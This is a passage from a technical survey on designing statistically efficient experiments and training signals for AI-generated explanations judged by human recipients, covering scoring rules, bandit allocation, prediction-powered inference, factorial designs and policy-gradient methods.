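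Riley and colleagues tried a correction that needs no earlier measure. They rescaled every translator's scores to have the same average and spread, which makes harsh and lenient raters comparable. This helped most in simulated studies that had not balanced systems across raters. The method only works if each rater sees several systems, because if each person sees a single policy, giving everyone the same average erases the difference between the policies.

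### Asking for more than a yes or no

A recipient who is 51% sure and one who is 99% sure click the same button. Asking for a probability recovers the difference. Let $q$ be the probability a recipient gives to the answer that turns out to be correct. The quadratic score is

$$S = 1-(1-q)^2.$$

The quadratic score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning people score highest on average by stating what they believe. Someone who thinks a post is 70% likely to be AI-written and states $r$ expects a score of $0.7\,[1-(1-r)^2] + 0.3\,[1-r^2]$, which is highest at $r = 0.7$.

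A graded score has a much smaller variance than a right-or-wrong outcome, but that alone does not reduce the number of decisions a study needs. If everybody states 60% for the answer they prefer, the score is 0.84 when they are right and 0.64 when they are wrong. The standard deviation and any gap between policies are then both a fifth of what they are with right-or-wrong outcomes, so the study needs exactly as many decisions as before.

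Scoring stated probabilities instead of right-or-wrong outcomes reduces the sample needed when confidence varies. If the probabilities people give to the correct answer follow a bell curve with a mean of 53.8% and a standard deviation of 15 points, 60% of people favor the correct answer. A better hint that raises the mean to 55.8% increases this share to 65%. The average quadratic score rises from 0.764 to 0.782, or 0.129 standard deviations, compared with 0.103 for right-or-wrong outcomes. With the quadratic score, the researcher needs about 950 decisions per policy instead of 1,470, or 35% fewer.

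A study that scores stated probabilities no longer measures decisions. The score improves when a hint raises people's confidence in a correct answer from 70% to 90%, although their decision would stay the same, and it barely changes when a hint raises their confidence from 49% to 51%, which does change the decision. If people will use the explanations to decide whether to have a biopsy, for example, the threshold at which they act matters more than their average confidence. Researchers can work out which way each person leaned from the stated probabilities, so they can report those leanings alongside the score and check that the two agree.

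Feng and Boyd-Graber gave more points for earlier correct answers. A correct answer halfway through a question was worth 0.3 points and one at the end was worth 0.05, based on how often such answers beat an opponent in past games. This suits a competitive game, but an explanation can score well by helping people answer faster without making them right more often.

People can also decide, read the hint, then decide again. Comparing each person's two decisions on the same case removes the effects of differences in skill and difficulty, and some of the luck. If a hint corrects 12% of decisions and spoils 7%, accuracy rises by 5 points and the change per person has a variance of about 0.19. Showing that the hint helps then takes about 590 people making two decisions each, compared with 2,940 people split between two groups.

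The saving is smaller for a comparison of two hints. If a rival hint corrects 14% and spoils 4%, detecting the 5-point gap between them takes about 1,120 people per hint instead of 1,470, and each person has to make twice as many decisions. The two-step procedure also makes people commit to an answer before they see the hint. They may then be reluctant to change it, or they may take the hint as a sign that they should. A user who reads an explanation before forming a view could behave differently.

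### More cases or more recipients per case

With 1,000 decisions to spend on each policy, a researcher could have one person judge each of 1,000 posts, or have 50 people judge each of 20. Suppose both policies write hints for the same $m$ posts and $k$ people judge each hint. Then the standard error of the gap is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{mk}},$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true gap from post to post and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of outcomes on a single post. The second term depends only on $mk$, the number of decisions per policy. The first shrinks only if there are more posts. The table takes $\tau$ to be 10 points.

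| Posts | People per hint | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.1 points |
| 100 | 10 | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 50 | 3.1 points |

One person per hint is best when posts are free. When posts cost money, for instance because an expert has to establish the right answer, the best number of people per hint is $\sigma/\tau$ times the square root of the ratio of the cost of a post to the cost of a decision. In this example, that is about five people if the two costs are equal.

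Riley and colleagues found the same pattern in their translation data. For a fixed number of ratings, rating each document once gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice. However, their raters were experts, and their data had only three ratings per item, so they could not test larger numbers.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They reported that, on a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item can be better than collecting fewer responses on more items. They fitted a simulator to ratings of how toxic or offensive online comments were, then used it to simulate responses from human raters and two models. One model matched the humans and the other was slightly distorted, and they tested how much data it took to tell which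 was worse.

The two studies differ mainly in what they average. Riley and colleagues ranked systems by their mean scores, in which one rater's harshness on one document cancels another's leniency elsewhere. Homan and colleagues mostly used distances, such as the absolute difference between a model's mean response and the human mean on each item. Distances are never negative, so noise in them does not cancel.

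Suppose a decision predictor accurately predicts that 60% of recipients will judge each post correctly. If a researcher checks it by having four people judge each post, the observed share will still differ from 60% by 21 points on average, and adding more posts will not reduce this difference. With 100 people per post, it falls to 4 points. When Homan and colleagues instead counted the items on which the better model came closer to the human responses, adding items helped more than adding responses per item.

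Recipient accuracy is a plain average, so a researcher comparing policies should follow Riley and colleagues and use many cases, but a researcher who wants to know how people respond to each hint needs many recipients per hint.

Homan and colleagues treated responses to different items as independent, although the same person usually rates several. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, dropped that assumption by resampling real raters together with their ratings. In one dataset, groups of raters had each judged a batch of 20 comments for toxicity. When the analysis ignored these groups, 500 ratings seemed enough to tell which of two simulated models was better, measured by how often its majority label matched the human one. Accounting for the groups raised the number to 2,500. This increase has the same cause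 as the design effect, but its true size could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold, because Pandita and colleagues tested only certain totals, such as 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500.

The best number of raters per item varied widely. For matching majority labels, it was one per comment in the toxicity data but 40 per conversation in a dataset where 123 people rated the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. A researcher planning a study of explanations would do better to calculate the number using their own measure and pilot data than to copy it from either dataset.

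### Sending recipients where they are needed

The designs described so far fix in advance how many people see each explanation. When there are many candidates, many of those people see explanations that are clearly poor. *Successive elimination* avoids this by working in rounds. In each round, the researcher shows every remaining explanation to the same number of new people, puts a margin of error around each score, and drops any explanation whose upper limit is below the leader's lower limit. The rounds continue until one explanation is left.

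The number of decisions this takes is roughly proportional to

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{\Delta_i^2},$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the gap between explanation $i$ and the best one. For the best explanation itself, $\Delta_i$ is its lead over the runner-up. Each explanation costs about as much as it takes to tell it apart from the winner, so poor ones are cheap.

Suppose the best of ten explanations has 65% accuracy, the runner-up 60% and the other eight 55%. Giving all ten enough recipients to establish a 5-point gap, with a correction for the 45 possible comparisons, takes about 31,500 decisions. Under successive elimination, the top two still need about 3,150 each, but the other eight trail the best by 10 points and can be dropped after about a quarter as many. The total is then about 12,600, plus an allowance for checking the results repeatedly, since each check is another chance to drop the wrong explanation.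 If the nine weaker explanations all had 60% accuracy, successive elimination would not reduce the total.

*Thompson sampling* instead aims to show people good explanations while it learns. It keeps a probability distribution for the accuracy of each explanation. When a recipient arrives, the algorithm draws a random value from every distribution and shows the explanation with the highest value. It then updates that explanation's distribution with the result. An explanation that has done badly appears less and less often, but a new one still appears sometimes because its distribution is wide.

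Williams, Kim and colleagues (2016), in *AXIS*, used this method to choose explanations of four math problems. They paid 150 people online to solve the problems and asked them to write explanations for later learners. A filter kept only explanations that were long enough and whose writers gave high ratings to both the explanation and their own knowledge. This left 9 to 12 explanations per problem. Thompson sampling then chose among them according to how helpful learners rated them on a ten-point scale.

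Williams and colleagues considered rewarding explanations when the learner solved the next problem correctly, but judged this too noisy and too dependent on things other than the explanation. The noise would indeed be large. With 150 learners and 12 explanations, each explanation would get about a dozen outcomes, so its measured accuracy would have a standard error of about 14 points.

Ratings let the system learn faster, partly because it treated a rating of 7 out of 10 as seven successes and three failures, as though ten people had responded. Every new explanation started with the equivalent of two ratings, a 9 and a 10, so that the system would try it. Two ratings of 5 were enough to lower the explanation's expected rating from 9.5 to 7.25. This way of counting assumes that ratings of the same explanation typically differ from their average by only about 1.5 points. If they vary more,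 the system treats its estimates as reliable after too few ratings.

Williams and colleagues then tested the results on 524 new people, measuring both accuracy and ratings and analyzing them with mixed-effects models. Accuracy rose by 12 percentage points from the first problems to the later ones among people who saw the system's explanations, compared with 2.7 points among people who only practiced. Explanations that the filter had rejected were no better than practice alone. The system's explanations did not differ significantly from an instructor's.

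The experiment shows that explanations written by learners can teach. It provides less evidence about Thompson sampling. The rejected explanations had failed the filter before the algorithm could choose among them, so the filter alone might account for the difference.

Feng and Boyd-Graber used decision outcomes to reward an algorithm that chose among 20 combinations of explanations for each question, based on the question and the player's record. Players whose explanations it chose scored higher than players who saw every explanation or a random selection. However, the part of the study with paid online workers had 20 people across five conditions, or about four per condition, so a few strong players could produce such a gap.

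Adaptive allocation makes the data harder to interpret. For example, two explanations that both have a true accuracy of 60% might each get 20 recipients, after which the one with the lower score is dropped and the other gets 180 more. The dropped explanation's score will average about 54%, because it was dropped after an unlucky start and no later recipients can correct its score. The other's will average almost 61%, so the data will show an average gap of about 7 points between two equally accurate explanations.

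The uneven split also wastes information. A comparison of 200 decisions with 20 is only as precise as a comparison of 36 with 36. To report the size of a difference, researchers can assign explanations at random to a fixed share of recipients throughout, or weight each outcome by how likely the algorithm was to choose that explanation. Running a new experiment on the leading candidates, as Williams and colleagues did, is simpler.

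### Adding predictions to human decisions

A decision predictor, or a language model asked to act as a recipient, can produce thousands of predicted decisions for very little money. Counting these as human decisions is unsafe, because adding more predictions doesn't reduce systematic error. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to replace participants with language models. In the largest comparison it describes, covering 156 published studies, models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. That would be a serious problem for research on explanations, whose true effects are often close to zero.

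*Prediction-powered inference* uses a limited number of human decisions to correct the predictions. The researcher collects both a human decision $Y$ and a prediction $f$ for $n$ cases, and a prediction alone for another $N$ cases. The estimate of recipient accuracy is

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y_n + \lambda\,(\bar f_N - \bar f_n),$$

where the bars are averages and $\lambda$ is a weight. If the $n$ cases happen to be easy ones, their predictions will tend to be higher than those for the other $N$, and the term in parentheses lowers the estimate. A predictor that is always 10 points too optimistic does no harm, because the error appears in both averages and cancels.

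When $N$ is very large, $\bar f_N$ has almost no sampling error, and the variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sigma_Y^2 - 2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,f) + \lambda^2\sigma_f^2}{n}.$$

This is smallest when $\lambda = \mathrm{Cov}(Y,f)/\sigma_f^2$. Substituting that value gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\,(1-R^2), \qquad R^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,f)^2}{\sigma_Y^2\,\sigma_f^2}.$$

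Here $R^2$ is the squared correlation between predictions and decisions. The required sample is proportional to the variance, so both fall by a fraction $R^2$. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) derives this rule of thumb. With an $R^2$ of 0.25, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 1,100 decisions per policy instead of 1,470.

The saving is smaller with fewer predictions, because $R^2$ is multiplied by $N/(n+N)$. One extra prediction per human decision gives half the full saving, and ten give 91%. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, the benefit leveled off at about 10 to 20 predictions per human label.

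The method was also tested on medical data. A model that predicted blood pressure from age, weight and similar facts had an $R^2$ of 0.26 and reduced the number of patients whose blood pressure had to be measured from 187 to 142. For skin cancer, a model that was fairly good at ranking images by risk reduced the number of confirmed diagnoses needed only from 1,334 to 1,296. Only 1.8% of the images showed melanoma, and the model's $R^2$ for such a rare outcome was below 0.05.

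Predictors can explain little of the variance in decision outcomes, although these outcomes are not rare. Even a predictor given the exact recipient accuracy for every hint could not reliably predict whether a particular person would guess right. In the running example, cases and explanations together account for about 10% of the variance, so $R^2$ could not exceed 0.10 without information about the recipient, or about 0.15 with perfect information about them. An $R^2$ of 0.10 would save only about 150 of the 1,470 decisions. An $R^2$ of 0.25 would require recipient accuracy to vary across cases with a standard deviation of about 24 points.

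A researcher also cannot add this saving to the one from using the same cases for both policies, because that design already removes differences in difficulty. Chen and colleagues show that in a paired design, the saving depends on how well the predictor anticipates the difference between the two conditions. For explanations, that means predicting which policy's hint will work better on a given post, which is much harder than predicting which posts are easy.

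Small samples bring another problem, because the researcher has to estimate $\lambda$ from the same few human decisions. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026) proved in *No Free Lunch* that using a weak predictor can give a worse estimate than using human data alone. For normally distributed data, predictions improve the estimate only if their correlation with outcomes exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of human decisions. At an $R^2$ of 0.10, that takes about a dozen decisions. A comparison of policies will have far more, but Shu and colleagues had only about four for each text-hint pair.

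The margin of error can also be too narrow. In a test on protein data with 20 labels and a correlation of 0.81, Mani and colleagues found that the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the labels alone. Estimating $\lambda$ on each half of the labels and applying it to the other half largely fixes this. Repeated decisions by the same person still need separate treatment because Chen and colleagues' formulas assume independent observations.

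Larger reductions in sample size are possible when a model has a lot of information about each person. In *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations*, Benomar, Al Marjani and colleagues (2026) gave language models summaries of what people had liked and had them predict those people's ratings of films, jokes, music and books. Combining five predictions with each human rating cut the sample needed to compare two items by up to 30%. Such histories are usually unavailable for people who visit a website to judge a few posts.

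Benomar and colleagues also tried using only the predicted winner. Their test requires less evidence for a significant result in the predicted direction and more in the other. The extreme case is a one-sided test, which needs about 21% fewer decisions if the prediction is right but has almost no chance of finding the difference if the prediction is wrong. The method helped with films, where the models predicted well, but with jokes the predictions were noisy and the test sometimes did worse than one that ignored them.

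## Finding which parts of an explanation deserve the credit

Comparing two policies shows which one writes better hints, but not why. The hint for the biology graduate's post had five bullet points, named several cues, quoted phrases from the post, and had a certain length and tone. The visitor read the whole hint and clicked one button. *Credit assignment* means working out which features of the hint made that decision right or wrong.

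A single decision can't show which feature of an explanation helped, because all the features were present at once. Finding out requires many explanations whose features vary independently. If hints that quote the post lead to more correct decisions than hints that don't, and the two groups are otherwise alike, quoting deserves the credit. This comparison averages over posts, so every post can contribute to it. Crediting one bullet point in one hint takes far more decisions, as does ranking two hints for a single post.

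### Testing several features at once

Suppose a developer wants to test four optional features of a hint, each of which raises accuracy by 5 points: a quotation from the post, confident wording, extra detail, and a cue about sentence structure. The simplest plan uses five groups of recipients, where one group sees plain hints and each of the other four sees hints with a different feature added. At 1,470 decisions per group, this takes about 7,350 decisions. Making the plain group twice as large as the others lowers the total to about 6,600, because all four comparisons use it.

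A *factorial experiment* needs far fewer decisions. The developer writes hints in $2^4 = 16$ versions, one for each combination of the four features, and assigns recipients to versions at random. To estimate the effect of quoting, the developer compares decisions made with a quotation to those made without one. Each other feature appears in half of the hints on both sides, so its effect cancels. The developer then regroups the same decisions by tone, detail and cue to estimate the effects of those features.

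The difference a feature makes, averaged over all versions of the other features, is its *main effect*. With $N$ decisions in total, its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{main}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt N},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single outcome, about 0.49. Detecting a 5-point main effect takes 1,470 decisions on each side, or about 2,940 in all. The same 2,940 decisions are enough for all four features, because every decision counts toward every estimate.

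Each version gets only about 184 decisions, too few to rank the 16 versions. *Optimizing cognitive-behavioral therapy for social anxiety disorder*, the protocol for a trial of four components of therapy, also describes 16 conditions. It warns readers not to treat the study as a 16-arm trial, because its purpose is to estimate what each component contributes. But if the effects of the features simply add up, the developer can estimate any version's accuracy from the main effects, with a standard error of about 2.0 points rather than the 3.6 points from using only that version's 184 decisions.

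The saving grows with the number of features. In *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST)*, researchers planning to test five components of a program for people with HIV calculated that they needed 512 participants for one factorial experiment and 2,560 for five separate experiments. A clinic has to deliver every combination it tests, but a language model can write 16 versions of a hint for almost nothing.

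A developer who is only screening features can also accept weaker evidence. A trial described in *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* tested seven components at a 10% significance level to avoid discarding a useful component too early. At that level, the hint experiment would need about 2,300 decisions.

### When features change each other's effects

The effects of features may not add up. In the following example, quoting the post helps only in short hints.

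| | Short hint | Long hint |
|---|---|---|
| No quotation | 55% | 60% |
| Quotation | 65% | 60% |

Quoting raises accuracy by 10 points in short hints and makes no difference in long ones. Its main effect, the average of the two, is 5 points, which is wrong for both lengths. Making a hint long removes the whole benefit of quoting, yet the main effect of length is zero. The *interaction* is the difference between the two effects of quoting, here 10 points.

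Measuring an interaction means comparing two gaps, as when asking whether explanations help more when the AI is wrong. Its standard error, $4\sigma/\sqrt N$, is twice that of a main effect, so detecting an interaction takes four times as many decisions as detecting a main effect of the same size, and 16 times as many if the interaction is half as large. For the hints, a 5-point interaction would take about 11,800 decisions, and a 2.5-point interaction about 47,000, more than twice as many as Shu and colleagues collected in four months. In *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials*, the required sample rises in the same way, from 664 to 10,624, as the interaction shrinks from 0.6 to 0.15 standard deviations.

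In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), the statistician Andrew Gelman considers a study that has 80% power to detect a main effect. If the interaction is half as large, the study has only about 11% power to detect it. In the hint experiment, if the true interaction were 2.5 points, the few statistically significant estimates would average about 8.7 points. A developer who tests all six pairs of four features also has about a 26% chance of at least one false positive even if no features interact.

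An interaction must be twice as large as a main effect, in points, to be as easy to detect. Some researchers believe the two are equally easy to detect, a belief that *most multifactor intervetions have interactions* (2020) traces to a statistics help page. The page correctly states that power is the same for regression coefficients of the same size if the analysis codes each feature as −1 or +1. But with that coding, a main effect of 5 points has a coefficient of 2.5, while an interaction with the same coefficient is a difference of 10 points. In the table above, the interaction is as easy to detect as the main effect only because it is large enough to eliminate the benefit of quoting in long hints.

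*When should factorial designs be used for late-phase randomised controlled trials?* points out that the savings of a factorial design depend on the features not interacting substantially. At 11% power, finding no significant interaction gives little reassurance, so testing the chosen combination on new recipients is a better check. If four 5-point effects are additive, hints with all four features should beat plain hints by 20 points. A follow-up with 1,000 decisions would measure that gap to within about 6 points, which is precise enough to show whether the features lose much of their value when combined.

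### A large experiment with randomized strategies

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) randomized how language models argued. Its three experiments included 76,977 adults in the UK and covered 707 political issues. Most participants talked with a model that tried to persuade them of a position, and rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

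Hackenburg and colleagues gave each model one of eight instructions at random. The basic one was only to be as persuasive as it could. Six others each specified a strategy: present facts and evidence, tell stories, cite what other people think, appeal to the person's moral values, listen before arguing, or argue as politicians do in parliamentary debates. The last described all the strategies and let the model choose. They also randomized other features, such as the model and whether it had information about the person, so one conversation could contribute to several estimates.

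The instruction to present facts and evidence changed attitudes by 2.29 points more than the basic instruction (95% confidence interval 1.84 to 2.75). The next best strategy gained 1.37 points. Appealing to moral values and listening first both did worse than the basic instruction, although earlier persuasion research had recommended them.

Few studies of decision outcomes could match this precision. The confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.23 points, and matching that with right-or-wrong decisions would take about 89,000 decisions for each of the two instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues needed fewer people because attitude ratings carry more information than a yes or no, and because they adjusted for each person's rating before the conversation. Only detecting a 2.29-point difference in accuracy, with 80% power, would take about 7,100 decisions per instruction, or 57,000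 for all eight. A factorial design does not avoid this requirement, because comparing two of eight strategies uses only a quarter of the data.

The result concerns political attitudes, which can't be scored as correct or incorrect. A strategy that changes people's minds could also make their decisions worse. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its checkable claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

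The reason the instruction worked is also less certain. Hackenburg and colleagues credit the number of factual claims, since strategies that produced more claims also tended to persuade more. Across strategies, each extra claim was associated with another 0.30 points of attitude change. But they randomized the instructions, which could change more than the number of claims. A model told to use evidence may also sound more serious or write longer replies. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, but with only eight strategies its 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99.

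They tested another possible cause, inaccuracy, by telling one model to use made-up information. This did not make the model significantly more persuasive. However, the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points compared with the ordinary instruction to use facts, so the test could easily have missed an effect.

### Why existing data can mislead

Shu and colleagues, who did not randomize the wording of hints, found a much larger contrast in their text-detection data. They classified hints by vocabulary, treating words such as "typo" and "awkward" as signs of a human writer and words such as "polished" and "balanced" as signs of a machine. People judged AI-written posts correctly 65.3% of the time when the hint suggested a machine and 37.3% of the time when it suggested a human.

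The 28-point gap may have little to do with the wording of the hints. As Shu and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison does not separate the effect of the hint from that of the post. The models that wrote the hints had read the posts, so a polished post was probably more likely to get a hint about polish. People might have suspected that a machine wrote those posts whatever the hint said.

An example shows how large a false effect this can create. Suppose the wording of the hints has no effect on accuracy. Half of the AI-written posts sound like a machine, and people identify 70% of them correctly. The other half sound human, and people identify 30% correctly. If 90% of the machine-sounding posts and 10% of the human-sounding ones get hints that suggest a machine, accuracy will be 66% with those hints and 34% with the others. The 32-point gap comes entirely from differences between the posts.

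Any real effect of the wording would also depend on whether a human or an AI wrote the post. A hint that suggests a machine probably makes people more likely to click "AI-written", which is correct for AI posts and wrong for human ones. In an experiment with equal numbers of both, the main effect of such wording on accuracy could be zero. The match between the wording and the post's actual author would deserve the credit, and a policy can produce that match only if it can tell the two kinds of post apart.

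A developer could settle the matter by showing different hints for the same post. One AI-written post in the data describes someone as "pumped but pretty nervous too" about a new job. A hint can present this phrase as a neatly balanced contrast, which suggests a machine, or as informal emotional language, which suggests a person. If the developer showed each hint to a random half of the recipients, any difference between the two groups' decisions could not be due to the post. Across a set of such posts, fewer than 50 independent decisions with each kind of wording would be enough to detect a 28-point effect. The paired hints should also be alike in length and number of bullet points, so that the effects of those features aren't confused with the effect of the wording.

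### Isolating one feature of a text

Changing only one feature of a hint is difficult, since a hint with a quotation also tends to be longer and more specific. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2025) distinguishes two effects a developer might want to know. The *natural effect* of quoting includes the effects of everything that usually comes with a quotation, such as extra length. The *isolated effect* is the effect of quoting when the rest of the text stays the same.

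A developer deciding whether to tell a model to quote the post should look at the natural effect, because adding quotations also adds length. The isolated effect is more useful to someone who wants to shorten the hints while keeping the parts that help.

Write $a$ for the feature (1 if present, 0 if absent) and $r$ for the rest of the text. If recipients see texts at random, the isolated effect is

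$$\tau = \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid a=1, r] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid a=0, r]\,\big].$$

The outer average uses the same mix of texts for both terms. Lin and colleagues estimate the effect from hints where the mix differs, so they weight each decision by $1/P(a \mid r)$, which makes unusual combinations of $a$ and $r$ count for more. If most hints with quotations are long, for example, the few short ones get large weights. Lin and colleagues combine these weights with a model that predicts the outcome from $a$ and $r$. The estimate is unbiased if either the weights or the predictions are correct.

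Both steps require a numerical description of the rest of the text. If the description includes only length, quoting will get credit for other features that may affect decisions. A richer description might use an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that a language model computes from the text. But an embedding also reflects whether the hint contains a quotation, so almost no hints with the same description differ in quoting, and the analysis has little to compare.

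The estimate becomes noisier as the rest of the text better predicts the feature. If half the hints contain a quotation and the rest of the text gives no clue about which ones, every decision has a weight of 2. If the rest of the text predicts the feature with 99% certainty, the rare exceptions have a weight of 100, and the result depends on a handful of decisions. The average squared weight rises from 4 to 101, and the variance of the estimate rises in proportion. The 2,940 decisions in the factorial experiment would then give an estimate only as precise as about 116 decisions with a weight of 2.

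To help researchers choose a description, Lin and colleagues propose a *robustness value*, which is the estimated effect divided by the product of the typical error in predicting outcomes and the typical size of the weights. The higher the value, the more the missing features would have to matter to reverse the sign of the effect. For a 5-point effect on decision outcomes, it is only about $0.05/(0.49\times 2) = 0.05$ even with ideal weights, so fairly weak missing features could reverse the sign in the worst case. In tests where Lin and colleagues knew the true effects, including one with simulated votes on Amazon reviews, their method recovered them.

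Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, create the variation themselves. They find a pattern in a language model's internal activity that corresponds to a feature, and strengthen it by different amounts as the model writes. A researcher can then randomly assign the resulting texts to readers. Strengthening one feature tends to disturb related ones, so the analysis has to adjust for other differences between the texts, using embeddings. Because the embeddings also contain information about the feature itself, Feldman and colleagues first remove the part that tracks its strength. In simulations, this brought estimates closer to the true effects than adjusting for the full embeddings did.

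Statistical adjustment cannot separate the effects of two features that always occur together. If every hint with a quotation is long, the developer has to write some short hints with quotations and some long ones without, as in a factorial experiment.

### Choosing among a few kinds of help

A developer can avoid most of these problems by choosing among a few ready-made kinds of help, without asking which features make them work. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried to learn which kind suits which person and situation. Participants chose which of two sets of exercises was better for a fictional person, such as an obese cook who wanted to lose weight and become more flexible. They got no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button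 that revealed both.

Buçinca and colleagues described each decision by five facts: which of four topics it tested, whether the AI's recommendation was right, how well the person had done on that topic so far, how well they had done on three opening questions, and whether they tended to enjoy effortful thinking (a trait psychologists call *need for cognition*). Together these make 64 possible situations.

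The researchers assigned help roughly at random to 142 people, who made about 3,400 decisions in this part of the study. They then applied *offline reinforcement learning*, which learns from data collected in advance, to these decisions, with the outcome of each as the reward. Because they ignored later rewards when optimizing accuracy, this amounted to picking the kind of help with the highest average accuracy in each situation.

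With 64 situations and four kinds of help, there were about 13 decisions for each combination, and only about 7 when the AI was wrong. An average of 13 outcomes has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so many of the learned policy's choices for individual situations must have been partly luck. But pooling all the situations where the AI was wrong gives about 200 decisions for each kind of help, enough to support broader patterns. The policy often withheld help in those situations, and mostly gave recommendations or explanations when the AI was right.

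In an experiment with 316 new participants, those helped by the policy were more accurate than those who always saw a recommendation with an explanation. In another with 964 new participants, the policy also did better than always showing an explanation alone or choosing the help at random. In that experiment, people low in need for cognition were right 77% of the time with the policy, compared with 73% for the AI alone.

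However, the policy's inputs included whether the AI's recommendation was correct, whereas a real system would have to rely on an estimate of how likely it was to be right. Hiding wrong advice is an easy way to improve decisions, so the experiments probably overstate what the method would achieve in practice. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that giving the policy this information is unrealistic.

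The evidence for matching help to personality is also weak when the goal is accuracy. To check whether need for cognition mattered, Buçinca and colleagues randomly reassigned people to the high and low groups 1,000 times and learned new policies each time. In about 10% of these random splits, the two groups' policies differed more than the real groups' policies did.

Buçinca and colleagues also tried to reward learning, measured by how people later answered questions without help. Because this reward came late, it could reflect any of the help a person had received. To make the credit clearer, they gave each person only one kind of help per topic within a block of questions, so a later answer on that topic could count toward that kind of help. The policy trained on this reward led to more learning than the accuracy policy only among people low in need for cognition, and only in the smaller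 experiment. They suggest that the signal was too weak and that none of the four kinds of help reliably taught people much.

### Asking people which parts helped

Another approach is to ask people to mark the good and bad parts of a text. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), raters read two long answers by a language model, highlighted passages they liked or disliked, gave reasons, and chose the better answer. This took an average of 455 seconds per pair, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds it took just to choose the better answer, because raters spent most of their time reading and comparing the answers.

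Raters marked about five passages per answer, nearly all of them as disliked. The model then rewrote these passages one at a time, and CH-Wang and colleagues trained it to prefer each new version to the one before. Human judges preferred the trained model's answers to those of a model trained on plain comparisons. The difference in ratings corresponds to a win rate of about 73%, although the confidence interval for the difference came close to zero.

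The marks help produce answers that people like, but they record opinions, as preference ratings do, rather than effects on decisions. When several raters saw the same answers, they agreed moderately on which was better but hardly at all on which exact passages to mark. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that raters may have left passages unmarked that they would have agreed were good or bad if asked.

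People who do make decisions can be wrong about what helped them, so asking them would not solve the problem. In the larger experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people high in need for cognition felt they had learned more with the accuracy policy than with several of the alternatives, but their scores on later questions did not differ significantly.

Marks are more useful as a source of hypotheses. If recipients often mark a bullet point as helpful when it quotes the post, a developer can remove bullet points of that kind from a random half of the hints and see whether accuracy falls.

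## What noisy rewards do to training

Reinforcement learning can use evidence that is much too weak to show which of two explanations is better. After each batch of decisions, the training algorithm changes the explanation policy slightly in the direction the outcomes favor, and progress comes from many such changes adding up. But each change is mostly due to chance, so a developer needs to know how the effects of chance average out and when they don't.

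### From a click to an update

The policy's behavior depends on its parameters, a long list of adjustable numbers written $\theta$. Once the policy has written an explanation $e$ for case $x$ and a recipient has decided, the algorithm computes

$$s = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(e \mid x),$$

the direction in which to change the parameters to make that explanation more likely. It then moves the parameters by $\eta Y s$, where $Y$ is the decision outcome and $\eta$ is a small number called the learning rate. A correct decision makes the explanation more likely next time, and a wrong one changes nothing.

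This is a *policy gradient* method, and it works because the moves are right on average. For a given case and explanation, outcomes average $p(x,e)$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[Y s] = \mathbb{E}[p(x,e)\, s] = \nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta),$$

which is the direction that raises recipient accuracy fastest. One decision per explanation is enough for this to hold. *Learning to Present* (2026), which describes training a model to make slides, makes the same point about automatic scores that vary from one run to the next: the variation leaves the gradient correct in expectation but makes it noisier.

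This plain form of the method is inefficient because every correct decision pushes the policy equally hard, including a lucky guess after a useless hint. The usual remedy is to subtract a *baseline* $b$, roughly the outcome to expect for that case, and move by $\eta(Y-b)s$. With a baseline of 0.6, a correct decision counts as 0.4 and a wrong one as −0.6. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) explains that this leaves the average move unchanged as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the explanation being judged. The probabilities of all possible explanations always sum to 1, so pushing every explanation up or down by the same amount has no effect on average.

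At 60% accuracy, the average squared reward is 0.60 without a baseline and 0.24 with one, so the baseline removes 60% of the noise. The baseline can also use the recipient's earlier record, because explanations are assigned to recipients at random. But in the running example, even perfect knowledge of the case's difficulty and the recipient's skill would only lower the 0.24 to about 0.21.

*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, gets its baseline from other explanations of the same case. The policy writes $G$ explanations, a different recipient judges the case with each one, and the algorithm standardizes the rewards within the group:

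$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}.$$

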